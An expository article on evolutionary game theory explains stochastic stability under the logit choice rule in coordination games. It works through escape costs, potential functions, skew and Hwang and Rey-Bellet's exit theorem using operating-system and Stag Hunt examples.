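# Stochastic stability under the logit choice rule in coordination games with many strategies

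## Coordination games, noisy choice and the long run

In a coordination game, each participant does best by doing what the others do. Examples include driving on the same side of the road, quoting prices in the same currency and installing the operating system that one's colleagues use. Such games have several stable outcomes, one for each strategy everyone could settle on. Each is a Nash equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), so the standard solution concept of game theory does not select among them. Stochastic stability is a method for doing so. It considers a population whose members revise their strategies one at a time, mostly well and occasionally badly, and identifies the outcome that prevails over the very long run when bad choices are rare.

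The long-run outcome can depend on how people make mistakes. Much of the early literature assumed that all mistakes are equally likely. Under the logit choice rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. This is more plausible, but it makes the long-run outcome considerably harder to compute when there are more than two strategies.

### A population and its conventions

The model has n agents and a payoff matrix A, whose entry A_ij is the payoff of playing strategy i against an opponent who plays j. Agents meet at random, so all that matters about the population is the share of agents on each strategy. The list of these shares is the population state x. Because the shares are non-negative and sum to one, the possible states form a grid of points in a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. With 100 agents and three strategies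 the grid has 5,151 points. An agent who plays i in state x can expect the payoff

π(i, x) = Σ_j A_ij x_j.

The game is a coordination game if A_ii > A_ji for every pair of different strategies i and j, that is, if the best reply to an opponent who plays i is i. Each corner of the simplex, where everyone plays the same strategy, is then a convention, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone. The loss L_ij = A_ii − A_ji is the payoff a player gives up by playing j while everyone else plays i, and in a coordination game every loss is positive.

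Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, illustrate this with a choice among Windows, OSX and Linux. A user of system i gains b_i from dealing with another user of the same system. When users of different systems meet, one gains a small amount d and the other suffers an annoyance of the same size. OSX users gain from meeting Windows users, Linux users from meeting OSX users, and Windows users from meeting Linux users. With the three benefits set at 4, 5 and 6 and d at 1, the payoffs are as follows.

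| Payoff of playing | against Windows | against OSX | against Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| OSX | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Linux | −1 | 1 | 6 |

Each loss is the difference between two entries in the same column. When everyone else uses Windows, a user who switches to OSX loses 3 and one who switches to Linux loses 5. When everyone else uses OSX, a user loses 6 by switching to Windows and 4 by switching to Linux. When everyone else uses Linux, a user loses 5 by switching to Windows and 7 by switching to OSX. Everyone would be better off if everyone used Linux, but no Windows user gains by switching alone.

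Hwang and Rey-Bellet compute an agent's payoff against the whole population, including herself, while Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, exclude her and let her account for the effect of her own switch on the state. In the second version, no mixed state of a finite population can be an equilibrium of a coordination game. If neither an i-player nor a j-player could gain by switching from the same state, adding their two conditions would give L_ij + L_ji ≤ 0, which is impossible because the losses are positive. The two versions differ by terms of order 1/n, which vanish in large populations.

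### The logit rule

In each period one agent, drawn at random, gets the chance to revise. Until her next chance she is locked in to what she chose. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, an early survey of such models, stresses that the agents are myopic as well: they weigh the payoffs that the present state offers and do not try to forecast where the population is heading. Under the logit rule, the reviser picks strategy j with probability

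p(j | x) = exp(β π(j, x)) / Σ_l exp(β π(l, x)).

The precision parameter β measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence and every strategy is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing anything but a best reply goes to zero. In between, the odds of one strategy against another are exp(β × the payoff difference), so equal steps in payoff multiply the odds by equal factors. In the table's Windows population, the three systems offer payoffs of 4, 1 and −1. With β = 1, a reviser stays with Windows about 94.7% of the time, tries OSX 4.7% of the time and Linux 0.6%. With β = 2, these probabilities become 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. Doubling the precision makes both mistakes rarer and increases the ratio of their probabilities from about 7 to about 55.

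Blume (1993) brought the logit choice rule into evolutionary game theory in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*. The rule has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with β as the inverse of temperature. Random choice also has a long history in psychology and economics, which Blume's later survey traces to Thurstone in 1927. Sandholm and Staudigl mention two well-known ways to derive the rule from models of individual behavior.

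In the random-utility derivation, the agent always takes the strategy that looks best to her, but she sees each payoff with a random shock added. Suppose that the shocks are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)), each divided by β. Strategy j looks best when every rival's draw falls short of j's own draw z plus β times j's payoff lead over that rival. Multiplying these probabilities together and integrating over z gives

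∫ exp(−z) exp(−S exp(−z)) dz = 1/S, where S = Σ_l exp(β[π(l, x) − π(j, x)]),

and 1/S is the logit probability.

The control-cost derivation does without shocks. The agent chooses the probabilities p_j themselves, and concentrating them on one strategy takes effort. She maximises her expected payoff minus an entropy cost,

Σ_j p_j π(j, x) − (1/β) Σ_j p_j ln p_j,

where the probabilities must sum to one. At the maximum, π(j, x) − (1/β) ln p_j takes the same value for every j, and solving for p_j again yields the logit formula. A large β now means that precision is cheap. Since the two stories imply identical choice probabilities, data on choices alone cannot separate misperception from economy of effort. Blume's survey is relaxed about the matter. It lists random experimentation, random preferences and, "most important, unmodelled bounded rationality" as grounds for assuming noisy choice.

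### What the long run means

An i-player revises and moves to j with probability x_i × p(j | x). This probability depends only on the present state, so the population's history is a Markov chain. For any finite β, each strategy has a positive chance of being chosen at each revision, so play can get from any state to any other in a finite number of periods (the chain is irreducible). The state can also stay the same for a period, which rules out strict cycling. A chain with these features and finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution μ, a set of probabilities over the states that another period of play leaves unchanged.

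Sandholm's notes, *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give two senses in which the stationary distribution μ describes the long run. The probability that the population is in state x approaches μ(x) over time, wherever it began. The proportion of time it has spent in x also approaches μ(x), along almost every history. Neither result holds without noise. If revisers never err, the population cannot leave a convention once it reaches one, so where play ends up depends on where it began and on who happened to revise first.

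Sandholm computes the distribution for a small example, the Stag Hunt. Hunting hare yields 2 whatever others do, while hunting stag yields 3 if one's partner does the same and 0 otherwise. For 100 agents with β = 4, virtually all the weight falls on the states in which 99 or 100 agents hunt hare. The population visits the stag convention infinitely often, but it is so much likelier to leave that convention than the hare convention that it spends almost no time there. Both kinds of departure are extremely rare, but only their relative rarity matters for μ. The example also shows that the long-run outcome need not be efficient, since everyone would get more if all hunted stag.

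As β grows, the stationary distribution typically concentrates on a single convention. A state x is stochastically stable if its stationary probability μ(x) does not tend to zero as β goes to infinity and mistakes become vanishingly rare. Sandholm and Staudigl use a slightly weaker condition, that μ(x) does not vanish at an exponential rate. For the logit rule and a fixed n the two conditions agree, because each μ(x) is then a ratio of sums of exponentials in β. Since μ(x) cannot exceed 1, this ratio either falls exponentially or converges to a positive number.

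The idea comes from Foster and Young (1990), in a paper also called *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. They argued that the evolutionarily stable strategy, the standard concept in biology, does not capture stability in a system that random shocks keep disturbing, and they added noise to the movement of the population as a whole. Three 1993 papers put the noise in individual decisions instead. Blume used the logit rule, and the other two papers used mistakes with a fixed probability. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, called these mistakes mutations and found that continuing mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modeled agents who respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally err. He found that when mistakes are very unlikely, the population typically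 plays one equilibrium almost all of the time.

### What a mistake costs

One could compute μ for each β and see where its weight concentrates as β grows, but this requires finding an eigenvector of a matrix with a row for every population state. The example with 100 agents has 5,151 states, and a fourth strategy would add many more. The theory instead compares the rates at which probabilities vanish as β grows. The cost of a step is the exponential rate at which its probability falls, so a step of cost c has a probability of roughly exp(−βc).

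Under the logit rule this rate has a simple form. Divide the numerator and denominator of the logit formula by exp(β × the best available payoff). The numerator becomes exp(−β × the payoff given up). The denominator now lies between 1 and the number of strategies, so its logarithm divided by β tends to zero. So does the logarithm of x_i, the chance that the revision falls to an i-player, once it too has been divided by β. Hence

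cost of a step from i to j in state x = max_l π(l, x) − π(j, x).

The cost of a switch is the payoff the agent gives up relative to the best reply, so a best reply has zero cost. The cost does not depend on the strategy the agent is leaving. In a population with 80% on Windows and 10% each on OSX and Linux, the payoffs are 3.2 for Windows, 1.2 for OSX and −0.1 for Linux. A switch to Linux therefore has a cost of 3.3, whether the agent was using Windows or OSX. The same switch had a cost of 5 when everyone used Windows, so the earlier deviations have lowered its cost.

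Mailath and colleagues used the rival model, uniform mistakes, and most later work adopted it. With probability 1 − ε the reviser plays a best reply, and with probability ε she picks a strategy at random. All mistakes are equally likely, so each has the same cost, which equals 1 when rates are measured against ln(1/ε) instead of β. Sandholm compares escaping a convention to swimming upstream. Under uniform mistakes the current is constant and only the distance matters, while under the logit rule the current weakens as the convention's payoff advantage shrinks.

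The choice between uniform mistakes and the logit rule can change which convention prevails in the long run. Sandholm alters the Stag Hunt so that hunting stag yields 7x² when a share x of the population hunts stag, while hare still yields 2. Stag becomes the better choice once x exceeds about 0.53, so the hare convention has the slightly wider basin of attraction (the set of states from which best replies alone lead to it). With 100 agents and ε = 0.1, uniform mistakes put nearly all the stationary weight on states where at least 88 agents hunt hare. The logit rule with β = 4 puts virtually all of it on the state where everyone hunts stag. The advantage of stag climbs to 5 within its basin, whereas the advantage of hare never exceeds 2 within its own. Leaving the stag convention therefore takes fewer mistakes but is harder under the logit rule, because mistakes that give up more payoff are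 less likely. Researchers still work with both rules. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) gives separate selection results for the two in two-strategy games whose agents care about risk. The proof for uniform mistakes counts steps against the best reply, while the result for the logit rule depends on an integral of payoff differences.

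### Adding up a path

One mistake rarely upsets a convention. It takes a run of them, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its steps, and a path of total cost c has a probability of roughly exp(−βc). Many paths may lead from one convention to another, but as β grows the cheapest becomes overwhelmingly more likely than any that costs more. The problem of how conventions break down thus becomes one of finding the cheapest paths. (A calculation with trees then turns their costs into the stable convention.)

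Suppose ten people use Windows and four of them switch to OSX by mistake, one after another. Under the logit rule, the first switch has a resistance of 3, the second 2.1, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.3. OSX is then the best reply, so the other six can follow with zero resistance. The total resistance of the escape is 6.6. Under uniform mistakes it would be 4, one for each mistake.

This example covers only one path. Some converts might have gone to Linux, or people might have moved between OSX and Linux along the way. When all mistakes are equally likely, the most likely path is the one with the fewest mistakes. When the probability of a mistake depends on payoffs, it also matters which mistakes occur and in which order, because each switch changes the probability of the next. This is why, as Sandholm and Staudigl noted in 2016, general results for payoff-dependent mistakes had been available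 only for two-strategy games, apart from some special combinations of game and choice rule.

Assuming a large population makes the search more tractable. The cost per agent of the escape to OSX is 0.66 with ten agents and 0.515 with 100, and it tends to 0.5 as n increases. The excess over 0.5 arises because only whole agents can switch, and such remainders complicate every comparison between paths in a finite population. In the limit they disappear, sums become integrals, and the cost per agent depends only on the payoff matrix. The convention in this literature is to let mistakes vanish first and then let the population grow, and this order can affect the results.

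### The marginal bandwagon property

Even in a large population the set of possible paths is vast, and the general results rely on a restriction on payoffs that Kandori and Rob (1998) introduced in *Bandwagon Effects and Long Run Technology Choice*. A game has the marginal bandwagon property if

A_ii − A_ji > A_ik − A_jk for all distinct i, j and k.

The advantage of i over j is greatest when the opponent plays i. Rearranging the condition gives the equivalent reading that Sandholm and Staudigl use: when someone switches from k to i, the people already playing i benefit more than anyone else. The condition involves three different strategies, so it places no restriction on a two-strategy game.

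It becomes easier to interpret once written in terms of losses. Substituting the definition L_ij = A_ii − A_ji three times gives

L_ki + L_ij − L_kj = (A_kk − A_ik) + (A_ii − A_ji) − (A_kk − A_jk) = (A_ii − A_ji) − (A_ik − A_jk).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when the marginal bandwagon property holds. The property is therefore a triangle inequality,

L_kj < L_ki + L_ij,

with losses in the role of distances, although unlike distances they may differ in the two directions. Going straight from k to j must involve a smaller loss than the two losses of going from k to i and from i to j. For the operating systems the tightest of the six inequalities is that from Linux to OSX by way of Windows, 7 < 5 + 3. In general the example satisfies all six when 3d is smaller than the smallest of the three benefits, which is the condition that Hwang and Rey-Bellet impose.

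The inequality excludes games in which a compromise strategy has a small loss against each of two strategies that have a large loss against each other. Suppose that people want to arrive at the same time, can choose nine, ten or eleven o'clock, and lose the square of the difference in hours if they mismatch. The loss between nine and eleven is 4, which is not smaller than the sum of the losses between nine and ten and between ten and eleven, 1 + 1 = 2. If the loss is instead proportional to the difference, the two sides are equal, so the inequality just fails. Many strategies that lie along a scale, such as prices, dates or levels of effort, raise this difficulty. The inequality suits rival technologies better, because there it mainly matters whether two people match.

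Under this property, if i is a best reply in some state and one more agent adopts it, i's lead over every alternative grows, so the population can reach the convention in which everyone plays i through best replies alone. Sandholm and Staudigl, following Kandori and Rob, show that in games with the property, play without mistakes can settle only at a convention, and they conjecture that this is true of every coordination game. When it holds, the search for the stable outcome can concentrate on the corners of the simplex.

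The general results on escape from a convention also assume that every subset of the strategies has a mixed equilibrium using exactly those strategies. This assumption is related to the total bandwagon property, also due to Kandori and Rob, which requires every best reply to a mixture of strategies to belong to that mixture, so that nobody wants to adopt a strategy that no one uses. In *Games with the Total Bandwagon Property*, Honda (2015) proved that a symmetric game with m strategies has this property if and only if it has 2^m − 1 symmetric equilibria, which is the number of non-empty subsets of the m strategies. The operating systems game has all seven: three conventions, three mixtures of two systems, and one state with about 41% on Windows, 30% on OSX and 29% on Linux, where all three systems give the same payoff.

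The marginal bandwagon property does not guarantee this by itself. Suppose each strategy earns 0 against itself, strategies 1 and 2 earn −4 against each other, strategy 3 earns −1 against either of them, and both of them earn −3.5 against strategy 3. All the triangle inequalities hold, and the tightest is 4 < 1 + 3.5. But if half the population plays 1 and half plays 2, each earns −2, while the unused strategy 3 would earn −1. No equilibrium mixes only strategies 1 and 2, and a population halfway between the two conventions would move toward strategy 3.

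## Two strategies, and games with a potential function

With only two strategies, the most likely path out of a convention is easy to find, because agents can leave the convention only by switching to the other strategy one after another. With more strategies, the path is harder to find, but if the game has a potential function, a single function of the population state determines which states are likely in the long run, and the stationary distribution has an explicit formula.

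### The cost of escape as an area

Let p be the share of agents on strategy 1. Writing the payoffs in terms of losses, the advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 is

π(1, x) − π(2, x) = p L_12 − (1 − p) L_21.

When everyone plays strategy 1, this advantage equals L_12. It falls linearly as agents switch to strategy 2, and reaches zero once a share L_12/(L_12 + L_21) of the population has switched. From then on strategy 2 is the best reply, so the remaining agents can switch without losing payoff.

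Each deviation costs whatever advantage strategy 1 still has at that moment. In a large population, the sum of these costs divided by n is the area under the line. The area is a triangle whose height is the loss and whose base is the share of agents who must deviate, so

R_12 = ½ × L_12 × L_12/(L_12 + L_21).

Here R_12 is the direct cost, the cost per agent of leaving convention 1 by repeated switches to strategy 2. Hwang and Rey-Bellet interpret the formula as the share of agents who deviate, which is the whole cost under uniform mistakes, multiplied by the average cost of a mistake, ½L_12.

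Suppose that agents get a payoff of 3 from coordinating on strategy 1, 2 from coordinating on strategy 2, and 0 from failing to coordinate. The first agent to deviate then loses 3 at convention 1 and 2 at convention 2. To upset convention 1, three fifths of the population must deviate at an average loss of 1.5 each, which is 0.9 per agent across the whole population. To upset convention 2, two fifths must deviate at an average loss of 1 each, or 0.4 per agent across the population. With 100 agents and β = 1, the probabilities of escaping conventions 1 and 2 are roughly exp(−90) and exp(−40). Escape from convention 2 is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely, so the population spends nearly all its time at convention 1.

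Convention 1 is risk-dominant, meaning that it has the larger loss from deviating. Both triangles have the same slope, L_12 + L_21, so the one with the longer base also has the greater height and area. The logit rule and uniform mistakes therefore select the same convention. Sandholm shows that every noisy best-response rule also selects this convention if mistakes that lose more payoff are no more likely, there are two strategies, and payoffs are linear in the population state. The result does not apply to his altered Stag Hunt because its payoffs are not linear, which makes the sides of the triangles curved. In the original Stag Hunt, the loss is 2 at the hare convention and 1 at the stag convention. The escape costs are about 0.67 and 0.17, so hare is selected.

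Subtracting one escape cost from the other gives a simpler expression, since L_12² − L_21² is the product of the sum and the difference of the losses:

R_12 − R_21 = (L_12² − L_21²) / (2(L_12 + L_21)) = ½(L_12 − L_21).

The same identity, R_ij − R_ji = ½(L_ij − L_ji), holds for any two strategies of a larger game, as long as no third strategy becomes the best reply along the direct path between them. It does not establish whether the direct path has the lowest resistance of all paths out of a convention, a question that arises only with more than two strategies.

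### One function for the whole population

A game has a potential function if the change in one function of the population state matches the gain of any agent who switches. For agents matched at random, this requires payoffs of the form

A_ij = C_ij + r_j, with C_ij = C_ji.

The first part, C, is the same payoff for both players. The second part, r_j, depends only on what the opponent plays, so it does not affect a player's own choice.

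Suppose that a reviser compares strategies by their expected payoffs against the n − 1 other agents. The potential V(x) is then the sum of the shared payoffs C over all pairs of agents in the population, divided by n − 1. When one agent switches from i to j, only the pairs that include her change, so V rises by exactly her gain in expected payoff. This requires C to be symmetric, because V includes one payoff per pair, and that payoff must be the same for both members.

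The stationary distribution then follows from detailed balance, the condition that between any two neighboring states x and y

μ(x) × P(x → y) = μ(y) × P(y → x),

where P is the probability of the move in one period. Any distribution that satisfies this condition is stationary, because each state gains from each neighbor exactly as much probability as it loses to it.

Let N_k be the number of agents on strategy k in state x, and let y be the state after one i-player has switched to j. The two moves have the probabilities

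P(x → y) = (N_i/n) × exp(βπ_j)/S and P(y → x) = ((N_j + 1)/n) × exp(βπ_i)/S.

The reviser faces the same n − 1 others in both directions, so the payoffs π_i and π_j and the logit denominator S are the same in both expressions. S therefore cancels, and detailed balance becomes

μ(y)/μ(x) = N_i/(N_j + 1) × exp(β[V(y) − V(x)]).

The distribution that satisfies this for all neighboring states is

μ(x) = (1/K) × n!/(N_1! N_2! … N_m!) × exp(βV(x)),

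where m is the number of strategies and K makes the probabilities sum to one. Blume obtained the long-run odds of any two states in this way, by chaining the detailed balance conditions along a path between them. Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, gives the formula for agents who count themselves as part of the population, which changes V only slightly. The derivation relies on agents revising one at a time, and potential maximization can fail when several revise at once.

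The factor with the factorials counts the ways of assigning n agents to the strategies in the required numbers. It favors mixed states but does not depend on β, so the exponential dominates it as β grows, and all the probability moves to the states where V is highest. No switch can raise V at such a state, so no agent can gain by switching. In a coordination game, this is true only of conventions. At convention i, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs contributes C_ii, so V equals nC_ii/2. The stochastically stable convention is therefore the one with the largest C_ii.

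In a game that pays 3, 2 and 1 for coordinating on strategies 1, 2 and 3 and nothing otherwise, the payoff matrix is symmetric, so C = A and convention 1 should prevail. With ten agents, V is 15, 10 and 5 at the three conventions. At β = 1, convention 1 is about 148 times as likely as convention 2 and about 22,000 times as likely as convention 3.

The same example shows why the definition of stochastic stability needs the limit of large β. If one of the ten agents moves from strategy 1 to strategy 2, V falls from 15 to 12, but any of the ten could make this move. At β = 1, the state with one such deviant is therefore 10 × exp(−3), or about half, as likely as the convention. At β = 2, it is only 2.5% as likely. In a large population with β = 1, the most likely state has about 85% of agents on strategy 1, 8% on strategy 2 and 7% on strategy 3. The number of ways to assign agents to strategies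 adds at most (ln m)/β to the growth rate per agent, where rates are measured in units of β. This bound vanishes as β grows, whatever the population size, so in these games the selected convention is the same whether mistakes vanish before or after the population becomes large.

The criterion uses C_ii, which can rank the conventions differently from the payoffs people actually receive. Sandholm and Staudigl give an example.

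| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Convention 1 gives everyone the highest payoff, 7. But anyone who meets a 1-player receives at least 2, whatever she plays. Subtracting this 2 leaves shared payoffs of 5, 6 and 5 on the diagonal, so convention 2 is stable. In general C_ii − C_jj = L_ij − L_ji, so the criterion amounts to comparing losses two strategies at a time, as risk dominance does. The comparisons cannot cycle, because each is a difference between two fixed numbers, C_ii and C_jj.

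The result also holds when agents interact only with their neighbors on a graph. Blume studies this case by adding up the shared payoffs over linked pairs. If the largest entry of C lies on the diagonal, having everyone play the corresponding strategy maximizes this total on any graph. Coordination games always meet this condition, because L_ij + L_ji = C_ii + C_jj − 2C_ij is positive, so C_ij must be smaller than the larger of C_ii and C_jj.

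### Potential and the cost of a path

The potential also gives the escape costs. In a large population, V(x)/n approaches

f(x) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j C_ij x_i x_j.

Sandholm and Staudigl show that the cost of a path is at least the drop in f from its start to its end, and equals that drop if agents abandon only strategies that are currently best replies. In the game with payoffs 3 and 2, f is 1.5 at convention 1, 1 at convention 2, and 0.6 at the mixed equilibrium between them, where 40% of agents play strategy 1. The drops to the mixed equilibrium are therefore 0.9 from convention 1 and 0.4 from convention 2, which match the costs calculated from the triangles.

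Transitions between the two conventions pass through the mixed equilibrium in either direction, so the potential there cancels from R_ij − R_ji and only the difference in potential between the conventions remains. Sandholm and Staudigl use this approach when the payoffs of finite populations only approach those of a potential game as n grows, in which case detailed balance can fail and the closed form for μ is generally unavailable. For three-strategy coordination games with the marginal bandwagon property and an equilibrium that mixes all three strategies, they show that the long-run probability of a state x still falls at a rate of approximately n[max f − f(x)], so the convention with the highest potential remains stable.

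### Skew

Most games with three or more strategies have no potential. The identity for direct costs leads to a test. Add it up around three strategies, from i to j, from j to k and from k back to i. The diagonal payoffs cancel, leaving

(R_ij − R_ji) + (R_jk − R_kj) + (R_ki − R_ik) = ½Q_ijk,

where Q_ijk = A_ij + A_jk + A_ki − A_ji − A_kj − A_ik.

Sandholm and Staudigl call Q_ijk the skew. It compares the off-diagonal payoffs on a round trip through the three strategies in one direction with those on the round trip in the other direction. The difference in cost between the two trips is half the skew. The table below gives the direct costs in the diagonal game and in the operating systems game, where Windows, OSX and Linux are strategies 1, 2 and 3.

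| Direct cost | Diagonal game | Operating systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.125 | 1.250 |
| Round trip | 1.692 | 2.477 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.125 | 1.250 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.167 | 2.227 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.400 | 2.000 |
| Round trip | 1.692 | 5.477 |

The two round trips have the same cost in the diagonal game, whose skew is zero. In the operating systems game, their costs differ by 3, which is half the skew's absolute value of 6. The sign of the skew depends on the direction of travel.

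Every potential game has zero skew, because the differences in potential around a closed circuit sum to zero. Conversely, a game is a potential game if its skew is zero for every triple of strategies. To show this, set r_j = A_1j − A_j1. Zero skew for strategies 1, i and j then gives A_ij − A_ji = r_j − r_i, so A_ij − r_j is symmetric in i and j, as a potential game requires. Two-strategy games contain no triple, so they all have a potential. With ten strategies there are 120 triples, and zero skew for all of them amounts to 36 independent equations on the payoffs, which an arbitrarily small change in one off-diagonal entry can violate.

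Skew also measures how much the order of mistakes matters. Suppose that two of ten Windows users switch by mistake, one to OSX and the other to Linux. With Hwang and Rey-Bellet's way of computing payoffs, the payoff losses from the two mistakes total 3 + 4.3 = 7.3 if the switch to OSX comes first and 5 + 2.9 = 7.9 if the switch to Linux comes first, although the final state is the same. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that the difference between the totals always equals the skew divided by n, here 6/10, wherever in the convention's basin of attraction the two mistakes occur. In a potential game the difference is zero.

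This dependence on order is why the closed form fails. Suppose Ann and Bob both use Windows, and each compares payoffs against the nine other people. Ann moves to OSX, Bob moves to Linux, Ann returns to Windows and then Bob does too. The other eight people don't switch, so their effects on the payoff changes cancel, leaving only the payoffs from Ann and Bob's meetings with each other. Those change by −3, 2, 2 and 5 at the four moves, so the movers gain 6/9 in total. A potential function would also have to rise by 6/9, which is impossible because the moves end in the state where they began.

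The same loop rules out detailed balance. Multiplying the balance conditions along a closed loop cancels the stationary probabilities, so detailed balance requires going around the loop to be equally likely in both directions, which is known as Kolmogorov's condition. For Ann and Bob's loop, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(6β/9), or about 1.9 at β = 1. Blume shows that under the logit rule detailed balance holds if and only if the game has a potential. Without a potential, probability keeps circulating around such loops even in the long run, and μ can no longer be found by comparing neighboring states.

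### Local potentials

The selection result still holds in some games that have no potential but are close enough to having one. Okada and Tercieux (2012), in *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, study a weaker concept due to Morris and Ui. In a symmetric two-player game with ordered strategies, convention i is a local potential maximizer if some symmetric function v of the two players' strategies meets two conditions. It must have its unique maximum where both play i, and any single step toward i must raise a player's payoff by at least as much as it raises v, whatever the opponent does. An ordinary potential has to match payoff changes exactly, whereas v only needs to bound them from below, and only for steps toward i.

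Okada and Tercieux prove that a local potential maximizer is stochastically stable under the logit rule if either the payoffs or the function v is supermodular. Payoffs are supermodular if a player's gain from moving to a higher strategy increases when others move higher. They also show by example that a local potential maximizer need not be stable if neither is supermodular.

A variant of the meeting-time game shows what the theorem adds. People choose nine, ten or eleven o'clock, gain from meeting later and lose heavily when they choose different times.

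| Payoff of choosing | against nine | against ten | against eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| Ten | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Eleven | −6 | 1.5 | 4 |

If the entry of 1.5 were 1, the matrix would be symmetric and eleven o'clock would have the highest potential. The extra 0.5 means the game has no potential function, but it only makes moving from ten to eleven more attractive. The symmetric matrix can therefore serve as v, and because the payoffs are supermodular, eleven o'clock is stable. The game also lacks the marginal bandwagon property, so results that depend on it do not apply.

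The proof compares Markov chains, which in this example follow the actual game and the symmetric game, whose long-run behavior the closed form describes. Revisers in the actual game are at least as likely to choose late times as those in the symmetric game. Supermodularity preserves this ordering, because each reviser has more reason to choose a later time when the population already meets later. The actual population is therefore at least as concentrated at eleven o'clock as the symmetric one.

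More general versions of the concept multiply the changes in v by positive weights that may vary across strategies. An earlier version of the paper by Okada and Tercieux restricts the theorem to constant weights. Because logit costs are payoff differences, rescaling only some of them can change which convention is stable. For two-player, two-strategy games, Okada and Tercieux also examine a modified rule, the relative log-linear dynamic, under which a maximizer with any positive weights is stable. In larger games, it is usually hard to check whether a local potential exists, and some symmetric supermodular games with only four strategies have no local potential maximizer.

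## The cheapest way out of a convention, with any number of strategies

Without a potential function, finding the cheapest escape from a convention means comparing a great many paths. The game with three operating systems illustrates the difficulty. The benefits are now 8 for Windows, 7 for OSX and 6 for Linux, and d, the gain or annoyance from meeting users of other systems, is still 1.

| Payoff of playing | against Windows | against OSX | against Linux |
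|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| OSX | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| Linux | −1 | 1 | 6 |

If 100 people use Windows and mistakes lead only to OSX, it takes 47 mistakes to make OSX the best reply. But each of the 47 people could have tried Linux instead. That alone allows 2^47, or about 140 trillion, sequences of switches, and people could also move between OSX and Linux or return to Windows.

Under the logit rule, the cheapest path need not be the one with the fewest mistakes. Sandholm and Staudigl solved the problem for three strategies using optimal control, and found that the likely escape path runs along an edge of the simplex, where only two strategies are in use. Their method allows paths to leave the simplex, where some shares would be negative, and then checks that the best path stays inside, which it may not do with more than three strategies. Hwang and Rey-Bellet avoid this problem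 by taking an arbitrary path out of a convention and rearranging its steps into another feasible path that costs no more.

### The exit theorem

Suppose that a coordination game has the marginal bandwagon property, and that every subset of its strategies has exactly one mixed equilibrium using all the strategies in the subset. The radius of a convention is the lowest cost per agent of leaving its basin of attraction. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that as the population grows, the radius of convention i approaches

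min over j ≠ i of R_ij, where R_ij = ½ L_ij² / (L_ij + L_ji).

This R_ij is the direct cost from the two-strategy case, half the loss times the share of agents who must switch. In the lowest-cost escape, agents therefore repeat a single mistake, switching from i to one other strategy until that strategy becomes the best reply. With ten strategies, applying the formula 90 times gives every radius. The payoffs OSX and Linux users get from meeting each other don't affect the radius of the Windows convention, as long as the game still satisfies the assumptions.

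| Escape | Loss L_ij | Share who must switch | Direct cost R_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows to OSX | 7 | 46.7% | 1.63 |
| Windows to Linux | 9 | 64.3% | 2.89 |
| OSX to Windows | 8 | 53.3% | 2.13 |
| OSX to Linux | 6 | 46.2% | 1.38 |
| Linux to Windows | 5 | 35.7% | 0.89 |
| Linux to OSX | 7 | 53.8% | 1.88 |

The radius is 1.63 for Windows, 1.38 for OSX and 0.89 for Linux. The most likely escapes form a cycle from Windows to OSX to Linux and back to Windows. This cycle depends on d. If d were zero, the cost of leaving OSX would be 1.63 by way of Windows and 1.88 by way of Linux, so the population would be more likely to leave for Windows. With d = 1, someone who tries Linux gains a little from each OSX user she meets, while someone who tries Windows suffers an annoyance. This lowers the direct cost from OSX to Linux to 1.38 and raises the direct cost from OSX to Windows to 2.13.

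The theorem has a counterpart for uniform mistakes, in which the share L_ij/(L_ij + L_ji) replaces R_ij. The most likely way out of a convention can differ between the two rules. Suppose that L_12 = 4, L_21 = 6, L_13 = L_31 = 2 and L_23 = L_32 = 5, which satisfies all the assumptions. Leaving convention 1 requires 40% of agents to switch to strategy 2 or 50% to switch to strategy 3, so under uniform mistakes the population most likely leaves for strategy 2. Under the logit rule, it most likely leaves for strategy 3. More agents have to err, but each gives up so much less that the direct cost is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for strategy 2.

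### Leaving the status quo first

The proof starts from an arbitrary escape path and improves it in stages. Suppose ten people use Windows and leave the convention by the following roundabout path.

| Step | Switch | Windows, OSX and Linux users before the switch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows to OSX | 10, 0, 0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Windows to OSX | 9, 1, 0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | OSX to Linux | 8, 2, 0 | 6.8 |
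| 4 | Windows to Linux | 8, 1, 1 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Windows to OSX | 7, 1, 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | Windows to OSX | 6, 2, 2 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Windows to OSX | 5, 3, 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Windows to OSX | 4, 4, 2 | 0 |

The total cost is 34.8. Windows and OSX tie before the last switch, and after it OSX is the best reply.

Windows remains the best reply until the population leaves the basin of attraction. Until then, the cost of a switch is the payoff from Windows minus the payoff from the system the agent adopts, and it doesn't depend on which system the agent gives up. At step 3, a Windows user switching to Linux would have incurred the same cost as the OSX user who does.

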